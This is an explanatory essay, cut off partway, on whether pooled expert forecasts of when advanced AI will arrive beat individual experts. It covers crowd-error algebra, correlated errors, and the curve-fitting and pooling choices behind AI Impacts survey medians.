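# Pooling expert forecasts of when AI will arrive: does the crowd's median beat the individual expert?

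## What it means to say that a crowd beats an expert

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that the combined judgement of many people is often closer to the truth than the judgement of one. In the usual illustration, people at a fair guess how many jellybeans are in a jar. In most tellings, the average guess is close to the true count, although most of the individual guesses are well off. Researchers apply the same idea to the future of artificial intelligence. They ask hundreds or thousands of AI specialists when machines will reach some level of ability, combine the answers into one forecast, and report its median year.

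Each guess at the number of beans in the jar equals the true count plus an error. Some people guess too high and others too low, so averaging the guesses cancels errors in opposite directions and leaves the true count, which is part of every guess. The average can be accurate even if nobody guesses well, as long as people's errors go in different directions.

The idea's founding story dates from 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton reported that the middle guess of an ox's weight in a contest at an English country fair was close to the true weight. James Surowiecki retold the story at the start of *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), the book that popularized the phrase.

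### Noise and shared error

Suppose a jar holds 1,000 beans and five people guess 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. Their errors sum to zero, so the average guess is 1,000. Errors like these are *noise*, the part of a person's error that is specific to that person, such as an arithmetic mistake. Noise tends to cancel out when guesses are averaged.

Now suppose the jar is deeper than it looks from the front, and all five people guess 300 fewer than they otherwise would. Their guesses are 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900, and the average is 700. Averaging cancels the noise as before, but it does not remove the *shared error*, the part that most of the group has in the same direction.

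In symbols, if T is the true count, b the shared error and eᵢ the noise of person i, then that person's guess is T + b + eᵢ. The average of n guesses is

T + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, provided that each person's noise is independent of everyone else's, but b stays the same. A thousand more people looking at the deep jar from the front would bring the average closer to 700 and no closer to 1,000. Someone who saw only the slips could not tell the two jars apart, because in both cases the guesses span 400 beans and are spread evenly around their middle. They would need the true count to learn that one crowd is right and the other is 30% too low.

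AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016, had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and the uncertainty band around the average forecast narrowed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the larger sample measured the average respondent's view more precisely, but the respondents' predictions had not converged. The band shows how well the survey measured what researchers believe and does not account for b.

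Forecasters of AI progress seem to have recently shared an error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments) had all expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Pooling the three groups' forecasts would not have corrected the error, because all three were wrong in the same direction. However, the comparison covers only one period, and a single surprise may explain many of the misses, since in early 2025 it was unclear whether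 the previous year's faster progress would last, and it did. This is too little evidence to establish that the same people's forecasts for the 2040s are also too slow.

### Four claims under one phrase

"The crowd beats the expert" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that the crowd's combined answer has a smaller error than its members have on average. A stronger claim is that the combined answer is closer to the truth than the answers of more than half the members. A third is that the crowd beats an expert picked in advance, such as the one with the best past record. The expert has to be picked in advance because somebody nearly always turns out to have done better than the crowd, and finding that person afterwards doesn't help anyone who needed a forecast. A fourth is that the crowd beats a simple trend line, which continues the recent rate of change without any judgement about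 the future.

On the same data, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Imagine that in the year 2000 five engineers forecast when a certain machine will first work, and answer 2002, 2004, 2012, 2019 and 2023. The mean and median are both 2012, so the choice between them doesn't matter here. Before the forecasts came in, the organiser had picked out the engineer with the best record, who then said 2019. A colleague extended the past rate of improvement in a straight line and got 2017. The table shows how the crowd's forecast of 2012 does if the machine arrives in 2020 and if it arrives in 2010.

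| | Machine arrives in 2020 | Machine arrives in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's error | 8 years | 2 years |
| Average of the five members' errors | 9.2 years | 7.6 years |
| Members further off than the crowd | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Error of the expert picked in advance | 1 year | 9 years |
| Error of the trend line | 3 years | 7 years |

If the machine arrives in 2020, the crowd beats its average member, but the other three claims fail. The crowd's forecast is further off than the chosen expert's and the ruler's, and it is closer than those of only two of the five engineers (one gave the same answer as the crowd, and two came closer). If the machine arrives in 2010, all four claims hold. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the organiser could not have used them in 2000 to tell which case would occur.

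The weakest claim is that the crowd beats its average member, and evidence for it is easy to find. When the combined answer is a mean, its error can never exceed the average of the members' errors, whatever the question and however poor the guesses. Someone who would otherwise pick a panel member at random therefore has good reason to use the mean instead. But few people who need a forecast would otherwise pick at random. They could ask one respected specialist or extrapolate from past progress, and a finding that the crowd beat its average member doesn't show whether it would beat either alternative.

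### What an AI timing forecast is

Unlike people guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar, forecasters of advanced AI first need a definition of what they are forecasting, and AI Impacts uses two. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing once machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) concerns occupations instead of tasks. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, respondents are to disregard work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), nevertheless describes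 FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question rules out.

The two events seem almost the same, since machines that can do every task can presumably do the tasks that make up any occupation. Yet respondents put them decades apart. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues, who had found a similar gap in earlier rounds, do not know what causes it, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. If the two events do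 coincide, at least one of the dates must be far off, and averaging the answers to each question would not remove that error.

The abbreviation HLMI can also mislead, because other surveys use it for easier targets. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked most of their respondents about human-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A forecaster could reasonably give that an earlier date than a machine that does everything.

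Another difference is that a jar guess is one number, whereas a careful timing forecast is a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. For example, a hypothetical researcher might put 10% on HLMI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080, which gives a 40% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2045. Her median year is 2045, where the curve crosses 50%, so she thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. If it arrives in 2035, her median is ten years off, but she has not made a blunder, because she gave it nearly one chance in four of arriving by then.

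Zhang and colleagues prefer curves to single dates because a curve gives a probability for every date, so its score can reflect how close the forecast came. Suppose a forecaster says that something will very probably happen by 7 July 2020, and it happens on 14 July. On a yes-or-no question the forecaster scores badly, although judged from a year earlier, most people would have called the forecast a good one.

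Forecasting HLMI also differs from guessing the number of beans in a jar because HLMI may never arrive, so there may be no correct date to guess. If a forecaster takes that possibility seriously, their cumulative probability of arrival levels off below 100%. If it levels off below 50%, the forecast has no median year.

### Why one year is a poor summary

Two people can share a median of 2045 even if one is sure that the event will fall within five years of that date and the other would not be surprised by 2028 or 2150. The pooled distributions from AI surveys look much more like the second person's. In the 2023 survey, the pooled curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the same answers, it did not reach 80% until 2110. "AI researchers expect HLMI in 2047" is a poor summary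 of a curve that gives a 10% chance of HLMI within four years of the survey and a 20% chance that it takes more than 87 years.

Adamczewski therefore advises against reporting the median year alone and suggests giving two points on the curve. He merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one estimate, which puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He also wants readers to see how much the respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the probability of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

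A crowd of experts who are each unsure can produce much the same wide pooled curve as a crowd of confident experts who contradict one another. In a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and half to differences between them. Averaging can cancel some of the differences between experts, but it cannot supply knowledge that all of them lack.

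Sarma and colleagues go further than Adamczewski and recommend that governments use such forecasts to lay out scenarios worth preparing for, rather than as point estimates to optimise around. This is sensible advice for a planner, but accuracy still matters because a government has to decide how much to spend preparing for an early arrival of AI and how much for a late one.

### How the jar came to AI

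People were surveying specialists about when human-level AI would arrive long before Surowiecki's book. Zhang and colleagues count 19 such surveys, the first from 1972. They write that because some aspects of AI progress are hard to quantify, another approach is to collect the beliefs of people with relevant expertise, "to better harness the 'wisdom of crowds'". They don't say in that passage what the crowd is supposed to beat.

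Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on their methodology that nobody can avoid guessing about the future. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is already acting on a guess, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than that unacknowledged one. She calls the survey results rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. In *Thousands of AI Authors*, she and her colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

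This is a modest defence. It compares the crowd with an official's unstated hunch, which is easier to beat than a forecaster with a good record. Grace also says that trustworthy quantitative models, where they exist, are better than the crowd's guesses. That leaves open whether a plain trend line is ever trustworthy enough to count as such a model.

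## Theory: when averaging must help and when it cannot

Simple algebra shows that the mean of a set of forecasts is never further from the truth than the forecasts are on average, but an individual forecast can still be closer than the mean.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Write xᵢ for the forecast of person i, m for the mean of all the forecasts and T for the true date. Each person's error is the distance from that person to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

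xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T).

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term drops out, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. That leaves

average of (xᵢ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − m)² + (m − T)²,

or, with the terms moved around,

(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the spread of their forecasts. Scott Page of the University of Michigan writes this as crowd error = average error − diversity, and calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

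The spread can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error can't exceed the members' average, and it is smaller whenever any two members disagree. The five engineers' forecasts of 2002, 2004, 2012, 2019 and 2023 have a mean of 2012 and a spread of 66.8 (in squared years). If the machine arrives in 2020, their average squared error is 130.8 and the crowd's is 130.8 − 66.8 = 64, the square of its 8-year miss. If it arrives in 2010, the crowd's squared error is 70.8 − 66.8 = 4. The organiser could have calculated the spread in 2000, since it depends only on the forecasts, but nobody could have calculated the average squared error then, because it also depends on the arrival date.

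The theorem has no term for an expert picked in advance or for a trend line, so it can't be used to compare the crowd with either. Nor does it imply that the crowd beats most of its members, because a few terrible forecasts can push the average error far above the typical error. Suppose nine people forecast 2031, a tenth forecasts 2130, and the event comes in 2030. The mean forecast is about 2041, which is 11 years off, while nine of the ten members are off by only one year.

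Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found a real case of this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a survey of economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In one forecast of US economic output, about 85% of the 39 economists came closer to the true figure than their mean did, because four others made very large errors.

The theorem subtracts the spread of the forecasts from their average error, but a wild guess increases both, so seeking out disagreement does not necessarily make the crowd more accurate. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a blog post that extends the result to other measures of distance, the more diverse of two groups is sure to have the better mean only if both groups have the same average error. In the economists' forecasts of output, Reia and Fontanari found that more disagreement went with larger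 crowd errors, though the correlation was weak, at 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead.

The guarantee also depends on taking a mean. If five people say 2030, 2030, 2060, 2060 and 2060, and the event comes in 2030, the median is 30 years off, while the average member is off by only 18. The median's guarantee is that no more than half the members can be closer to the truth than it is, because every member on the other side of it from the truth is at least as far off. A single answer of "never" leaves the group without a mean date, but the group still has a median year as long as most respondents name one. When a survey averages people's probabilities for each year, the mean's guarantee applies to each averaged probability, but not to the median year read off the resulting curve.

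### Estimates on both sides of the truth

Squared error can make averaging look useful even when it doesn't reduce the average miss in years. Suppose one forecaster says 2030, another says 2050, and the event comes in 2060. They are 30 and 10 years off, an average of 20, and their mean forecast of 2040 is also 20 years off. But the mean's squared error is 400, while the forecasters' average squared error is 500, because squaring gives more weight to large misses. If the event comes in 2045 instead, the forecasters are 15 and 5 years off, and their mean is 5 years off, which is half their average miss of 10.

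The difference is that 2045 lies between the two forecasts. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates *bracket* the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. Averaging lowers the absolute error, the number of years by which a forecast misses, only when the estimates bracket the truth. Over a series of questions, the average of two judges' estimates is more accurate than the average judge if the two bracket the truth even once. Many participants in Larrick and Soll's experiments wrongly thought that averaging two judges would only match the accuracy of the average one.

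In a larger group of n forecasters, the late forecasts overshoot by a total of A years and the early ones fall short by a total of B years. The members' average miss is (A + B)/n, and the crowd's miss is |A − B|/n. Averaging therefore makes the miss smaller by twice the smaller total, divided by n.

If the engineers' machine arrives in 2020, only the forecast of 2023 is too late, by 3 years, so averaging reduces the error by 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 years. If it arrives in 2010, the early forecasts fall short by a total of 14 years and the late ones overshoot by 24, so averaging reduces the error by 2 × 14/5 = 5.6 years. The spread is the same in both cases, but the forecasts are much better balanced around 2010. *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) describes the two extremes. The crowd is exactly right when the total overshoot equals the total shortfall,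 and its absolute error equals its members' average absolute error when everyone errs on the same side.

One-sided errors also weaken the claim that the crowd beats most of its members. Suppose the forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 years. If their mean is 2 years off, about 8% of members are closer to the true date than the mean is. If the mean is 20 years off, about 48% are closer, so the crowd beats only slightly more than half of its members.

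Real forecasters seem to fall between these cases. Across 8,650 sets of economic forecasts, Reia and Fontanari found that the mean beat most of the economists 66.8% of the time and all of them 1.7% of the time. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who disagreed just as much but whose guesses were centred on the true value, the mean beat most of them 99.8% of the time and all of them 16.3% of the time. The real crowds therefore did much worse than they would have if individual errors had cancelled out. Reia and Fontanari conclude that crowds are famous mainly because people remember their successes. That seems a little harsh, since beating the majority two times in three is still useful to someone who would otherwise ask an economist at random.

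### Correlated errors

The theorem and the bracketing rule can be applied only once the true date is known. Deciding how much to trust a panel before then requires an estimate of its expected error, which depends on how the members' errors are related.

As with the jar, suppose that each of n equally good forecasters answers T + b + eᵢ, where b is the shared error. The personal deviation eᵢ averages zero and has standard deviation σ, but any two people's deviations may now be correlated, with correlation ρ. This is 0 if one person's deviation doesn't help predict another's and 1 if the two are always identical. The shared error b is in the same direction on every question, whereas correlated deviations might make the whole panel too early on one question and too late on the next. If everyone has just read the same persuasive article, their answers will shift together, but the next article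 may shift them back.

The panel's average deviation is (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n. Squaring the sum in brackets gives n squares, each with an expected value of σ², and n(n − 1) products of two different people's deviations, each with an expected value of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The shared error adds b², so

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

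Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. In effect, the fraction ρ of σ² that is common to the panel remains, while the rest is noise that averages out. Page's more general version, which allows for forecasters of unequal quality, is the squared bias, plus the average variance divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance.

Suppose 300 experts forecast an arrival date and σ is 20 years. If their deviations are independent, the typical error of their average (the square root of the expected squared error) is 20/√300, or about 1.2 years. If ρ is 0.3, the typical error is about 11 years, and a shared error of 10 years raises it to 14.9. The table gives the typical error in years for panels of different sizes.

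| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 and b = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 17.1 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 11.4 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 15.5 | 14.9 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from one expert to ten removes nearly 8 years of error, and going from ten to 300 removes about one more year. The first few people matter most even in easy guessing games. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes Jack Soll asking a class how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a water bottle. A single student's guess is off by $45 on average, the mean of two guesses by $35, and the mean of three by $30.

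Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, turned the effect of correlation into a head count. Ignoring any shared error b, n experts with correlation ρ are worth as much as

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 300 experts at ρ = 0.3 that is 300/90.7, or about 3.3. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ and never passes it, so a million such experts would still be worth fewer than three and a half independent ones. Clemen and Winkler called limits of this kind "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, sum up the result by saying that an extra correlated expert usually brings very little new information.

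It is hard to estimate ρ for AI researchers, because doing so takes many questions with known answers, and the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be a single event. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from other fields. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year, the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Studies of economic modelling found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between experts. These figures may overstate ρ, because forecasts can be correlated even when their errors are not. For example, two perfect forecasters would give the same answers but have no errors.

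Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. In their model, each expert weighs a set of clues and makes some random mistakes. Experts agree more if they give the clues similar weights, but the correlation among the clues matters most. If all the clues point the same way, two experts who rely on different ones will still reach much the same answer. AI researchers see many of the same benchmark results and new models, and these tend to improve together, so ρ is unlikely to be close to zero.

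The formula also assumes that σ is stable, which may be wrong. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) looked at studies where researchers could check experts' estimates against the truth. The percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses were much more common than on a bell curve. The mean of such estimates may not stabilize as more people join, because one new answer can outweigh hundreds of earlier ones. Cooke also found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well their panel performed.

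A crowd's median has similar problems. It falls before 2040 exactly when most members' own forecasts do, so it amounts to a majority vote on whether AI will arrive by then. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority votes work well only if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. With 301 independent voters, the majority is almost certain to be right if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong if each has a 40% chance. In the second case, adding voters makes a wrong majority even more likely.

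### When one expert does better

An organiser who can pick an expert in advance should do so if that person's expected squared error is smaller than the panel's. The panel of 300 with ρ = 0.3 and a shared error of 10 years has a typical error of 14.9 years. An expert with the same shared error beats this panel if the standard deviation of their personal deviation is below 11 years, a little over half that of their colleagues. An expert without the shared error beats it even with a standard deviation of almost 15 years. To beat a panel of 300 with no shared error and no correlation, an expert would need a typical error below 1.2 years, and it is hard to imagine anybody forecasting HLMI that well.

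This assumes that the organiser knows who the good expert is. Suppose one member of the panel has a typical error of 10 years and all the others have 22.4. The expected squared error is 100 if the organiser picks the right person and 500 otherwise, compared with 221 for the panel's average forecast. Picking one expert therefore beats averaging only if the organiser has at least a 70% chance of choosing correctly.

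Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) build this kind of uncertainty into their definition in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*. They call a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than one member drawn at random, with some members possibly more likely to be drawn than others. A simple average always meets this definition when all members are equally likely to be drawn, but it can fail when the draw favours skilled members. Some weighted average meets it whatever the probabilities, which follows from the theorem about spread. For example, if the draw picks Ann with probability 70% and Ben with probability 30%, we can weight their forecasts by 0.7 and 0.3, and the combined forecast's expected squared error can't be larger than the draw's.

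Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that averaging is almost always better than choosing one member, even if the members are biased, unless the choice is practically certain to find the best one. The 70% threshold above is less demanding, and if ρ were 0.6 instead of 0.3, a 40% chance of choosing correctly would be enough. But both thresholds assume one expert is more than twice as accurate as everybody else, and with a smaller gap in skill the organiser would need to be surer. Whether past records or smaller panels can identify such an expert is an empirical question.

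They also find that a crowd gains most over its members when their errors are negatively correlated rather than independent, so that one person tends to be too early when another is too late. They compare this to hedging a portfolio with an asset that does well when the others do badly. Large panels can't have much negative correlation, because an expected squared error can't be negative, and by the formula ρ therefore can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). For two people that allows a perfect hedge, but for 300 the limit is −1/299, which is practically zero. If a large panel already leans one way, the useful person to add is someone who leans the other way.

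Calling a crowd "wise" in this sense also only compares it with its members. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people had made biased predictions about sports results, and found that the crowd was wise but not particularly accurate.

A trend line can take the individual expert's place in the comparison with the crowd, with its own bias and typical error. The theory doesn't predict which will be more accurate. If most experts forecast by extending recent progress, their average will share most of the trend line's error, and surveying them would add little. The crowd would add more if its members knew about something likely to change the trend.

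### Evidence that averaging cannot put together

A group can also fail when every member reasons perfectly, because the knowledge that matters is split between them. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) gives an extreme example. Two people each see a different toss of a fair coin. The outcome is the XOR of the two tosses, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whatever toss a person has seen, the chance of a 1 is still 50%, so both people always report 50%. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the outcome, but no rule for combining their reports can find it, since the reports are the same every time. The best forecast anyone can make from the reports is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25.

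Milder versions could easily arise in AI forecasting. Suppose a machine will work by 2035 if and only if a new chip and a new algorithm both succeed, and each has an even chance. One specialist knows how the chip will turn out, and another knows how the algorithm will. If both will succeed, each specialist says 50%, so the average is also 50%, even though their combined knowledge shows that the machine will work. A rule tailored to this case could turn two answers of 50% into certainty, but somebody would first have to know how the specialists' evidence fits together.

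To get a useful result, Song and colleagues exclude cases like these with a condition called *weak substitutes*. Under this condition, already having other evidence never increases how much a new piece improves the forecast. The coins break the condition because the first toss improves nothing and the second removes all the error. Overlapping evidence meets it. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and each expert independently has an even chance of learning the answer and otherwise learns nothing. The first expert's evidence then cuts the expected squared error by 1/8, the second's by a further 1/16 and the third's by 1/32.

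Under this condition, Song and colleagues derive the best way to combine n experts' medians into a single forecast of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. They measure a rule by its *regret*, the extra squared error compared with someone who sees all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together, and they look for the rule whose regret is smallest in the worst case. The winner is

forecast = 1/2 + (1/n) × (average reported median − 1/2).

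The forecast gives the average of the n experts' medians a weight of only 1/n and gives the remaining weight to the middle of the range. If ten experts' medians average 0.9 and the middle of the range is 0.5, the forecast is 0.54.

Nearly ignoring ten experts can make sense when they report only medians, because a median can hide a great deal. On a yes-or-no question, with yes as 1 and no as 0, an expert who puts yes at 51% and an expert who is certain of it both have a median of 1. If ten experts each put yes at 51%, their medians average to 1, which implies certainty. In the worst case, averaging ten medians has a regret of 0.45, whereas always answering 1/2 has a regret of at most 0.25. The optimal rule reduces this only to 0.2475. If each expert gives an 80% range instead, no rule based on those ranges beats the constant answer in the worst case, however many experts there are.

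Plain averaging does much better if the experts report their expected value, which on a yes-or-no question is the probability they give to yes. Averaging is then the optimal rule, with a worst-case regret of 0.225 for ten experts. This is some reason to ask researchers for the probability that HLMI will exist by a given year, and to average those probabilities, instead of asking for a median date.

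The rule for medians doesn't apply to arrival dates, because it assumes a bounded outcome and an arrival date has no upper limit. A limit could be imposed, but the choice of limit would largely determine the forecast. Suppose 300 experts' median dates average 2046. If the permitted range is 2026 to 2126, the rule gives a date just before 2076. If the range extends to 2226, it gives a date just before 2126.

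These results also don't show that plain averaging of medians does badly in practice. Song and colleagues have not tested their rules on real forecasts, and the worst cases come from a secret-sharing scheme, in which pieces of evidence reveal nothing until enough are combined to reveal everything. AI researchers' knowledge probably overlaps in more ordinary ways.

### Conditions for improvement

- A mean beats its average member in squared error whenever the members disagree. It does so in absolute error only if their forecasts fall on both sides of the truth.
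- It reliably beats most of its members only if the error they share is small compared with their spread, and a few extreme answers don't drag it away from the rest.
- Adding people helps as long as their errors are not too correlated with those of the people already on the panel. Their combined worth can never exceed that of 1/ρ independent experts.
- The crowd beats a chosen expert or a trend line if the error that averaging leaves in place is smaller than that rival's whole error. Against experts, it can also win because nobody knows which one to choose.
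- Members' evidence has to be informative separately. If it only makes sense when put together, they need to talk to each other.

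## How many distributions are turned into one

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' 2023 survey comes from the answers of 1,714 people, only half of whom were asked to name a year. Analysts drew a cumulative curve through each person's answers and combined the curves into one. Both steps involve choices, some of which can move the result by decades.

### One respondent's curve

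Each respondent's answers form three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the years, while the other half received fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead, for HLMI) and estimated the probabilities. Analysts can't average these two kinds of answer directly, so they first turn each person's three points into a full curve.

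For the hypothetical researcher whose 10%, 50% and 90% years were 2030, 2045 and 2080, the three points lie 7, 22 and 57 years after 2023. Grace and colleagues fit a *gamma* curve to such points. It starts at 0% on the date of the survey and climbs smoothly to 100%, and two numbers determine its course: a shape and a scale, which stretches it along the time axis. When the shape is 2, the probability of arrival within t years is

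F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s)e^(−t/s),

where s is the scale. A scale of 13.1 years gives 10% at 7 years and 50% at 22 years, as she said, but 93% at 57 years instead of 90%. The curve reaches 90% in 2074, six years before she does. Changing the shape or scale to meet her third point would pull the curve away from at least one of the others, because two adjustable numbers can generally match two points but not three.

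The analyst therefore needs a *loss function*, a formula that measures how badly a curve fits, and picks the curve with the smallest loss. The published analysis uses the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. By that measure, a fitted 60% in place of 50% is about as bad as a fitted 99.98% in place of 90%. Adamczewski found a respondent who had put 90% on arrival within 150 years but whose fitted curve put 99.98% on it, which multiplied the respondent's odds by 777.

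Adamczewski prefers the *log loss*. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Relative to a perfect fit, log loss penalises a curve that turns 90% into 99.98% more than 25 times as heavily as one that turns 50% into 60%. When a gamma curve can't match all three points, minimising squared error tends to produce a curve that matches two and misses the third. In the worst cases, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one. Adamczewski judges that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses.

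These misfits have little effect on the pooled curve, which barely moved when Adamczewski tried the log loss, other standard families of curves, and his own proprietary family that passes through all three points. He doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. It probably helps that the worst-fitted point was never the 50% point, which has the most influence on the median year.

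A fitted curve also has to cover years the respondent wasn't asked about. For full automation of labour (FAOL), respondents asked about fixed years gave median answers of 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve that matches the last two answers reaches 50% after about 158 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice, matches them equally well but reaches 50% after about 229 years. Someone who gave those answers expressed no view about which curve is right, and respondents never saw the curves analysts fitted. A gamma curve also can't represent the belief that a machine may never arrive, because it always approaches 100% eventually.

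### Pooling the probabilities for one year

Suppose five experts have curves that give 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% for arrival by 2040. The *mean pool* averages them:

(5 + 10 + 30 + 60 + 90)/5 = 39%.

Repeating this for every year produces a pooled curve, and AI Impacts combines its respondents' forecasts this way. The *median pool* takes the middle probability for each year, which is 30% for 2040.

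The *geometric mean of odds* first converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), so the five experts' odds are 1/19, 1/9, 3/7, 3/2 and 9. Multiplying them gives about 0.034, and the fifth root of that is 0.508. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.508/1.508, or about 34%.

The three answers are fairly close here, but they change by very different amounts if the most sceptical expert becomes more sceptical. In the table, only that expert's probability varies.

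| Most sceptical expert | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 30% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 30% | 19% |
| 0% | 38% | 30% | 0% |

Adamczewski finds the geometric mean of odds appealing in theory because it takes account of how extreme an answer is. A forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% is making a claim ten times as strong, and the mean almost ignores the difference. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you have no idea which to trust, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, while the average is 5.5%. The average is what you should believe if you think there is an even chance that each expert's probability is the right one. The disagreement is largely about whether very low and very high answers come from knowledge or from overconfidence. (Extremizing, which moves a pooled probability further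 from 50%, is a separate adjustment that an analyst can make after pooling.)

The argument is moot for AI Impacts' data because many respondents gave answers of 0% or 100%. With the geometric mean of odds, a single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and the result is undefined if both occur. An analyst could replace the extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the replacement. If the sceptic's 0% is replaced with 1%, the five experts' pooled probability is 27%, and with 0.1% it is 19%. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly reproduces the survey's mean pool if he raises everything below 10% to 10% and lowers everything above 90% to 90%. He thinks this discards a lot of information, particularly since the survey asked people for the years in which they expected the probability to reach 10% and 90%.

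That leaves the mean and the median. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median pool started below the mean pool and later overtook it. For early years, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull up the mean but not the median. For distant years, most people are nearly certain that the milestone will have happened, and a sceptical minority pulls the mean down.

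The difference is largest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents' curves form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. If 51% of a group are sure that a machine won't exist by some year and 49% are sure that it will, the median is 0% and the mean is 49%. If 2% of the group switch to the second view, the median jumps to 100% and the mean rises to 51%. A median pool can therefore climb steeply from one year to the next, as though the group knew the date well, merely because the majority changes.

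A mean pool has the opposite weakness. If a quarter of respondents think AI will never arrive, the pooled probability that it will arrive can't exceed 75%, however certain everyone else is. Analysts who want something between the mean and the median can use a *trimmed mean*, which drops the most extreme answers before averaging. Without the 5% and 90% answers, the five experts' average is 33%.

### Averaging years instead of probabilities

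An analyst can also choose a probability, find the year in which each person's curve reaches it, and average the years. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call this horizontal averaging, since it runs along the time axis of a graph, and call averaging the probabilities at each year vertical averaging. If Fᵢ is the curve of person i, and Fᵢ⁻¹(p) is the year in which it reaches probability p, the two averages are

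vertical: F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]/n

horizontal: F⁻¹(p) = [F₁⁻¹(p) + … + Fₙ⁻¹(p)]/n.

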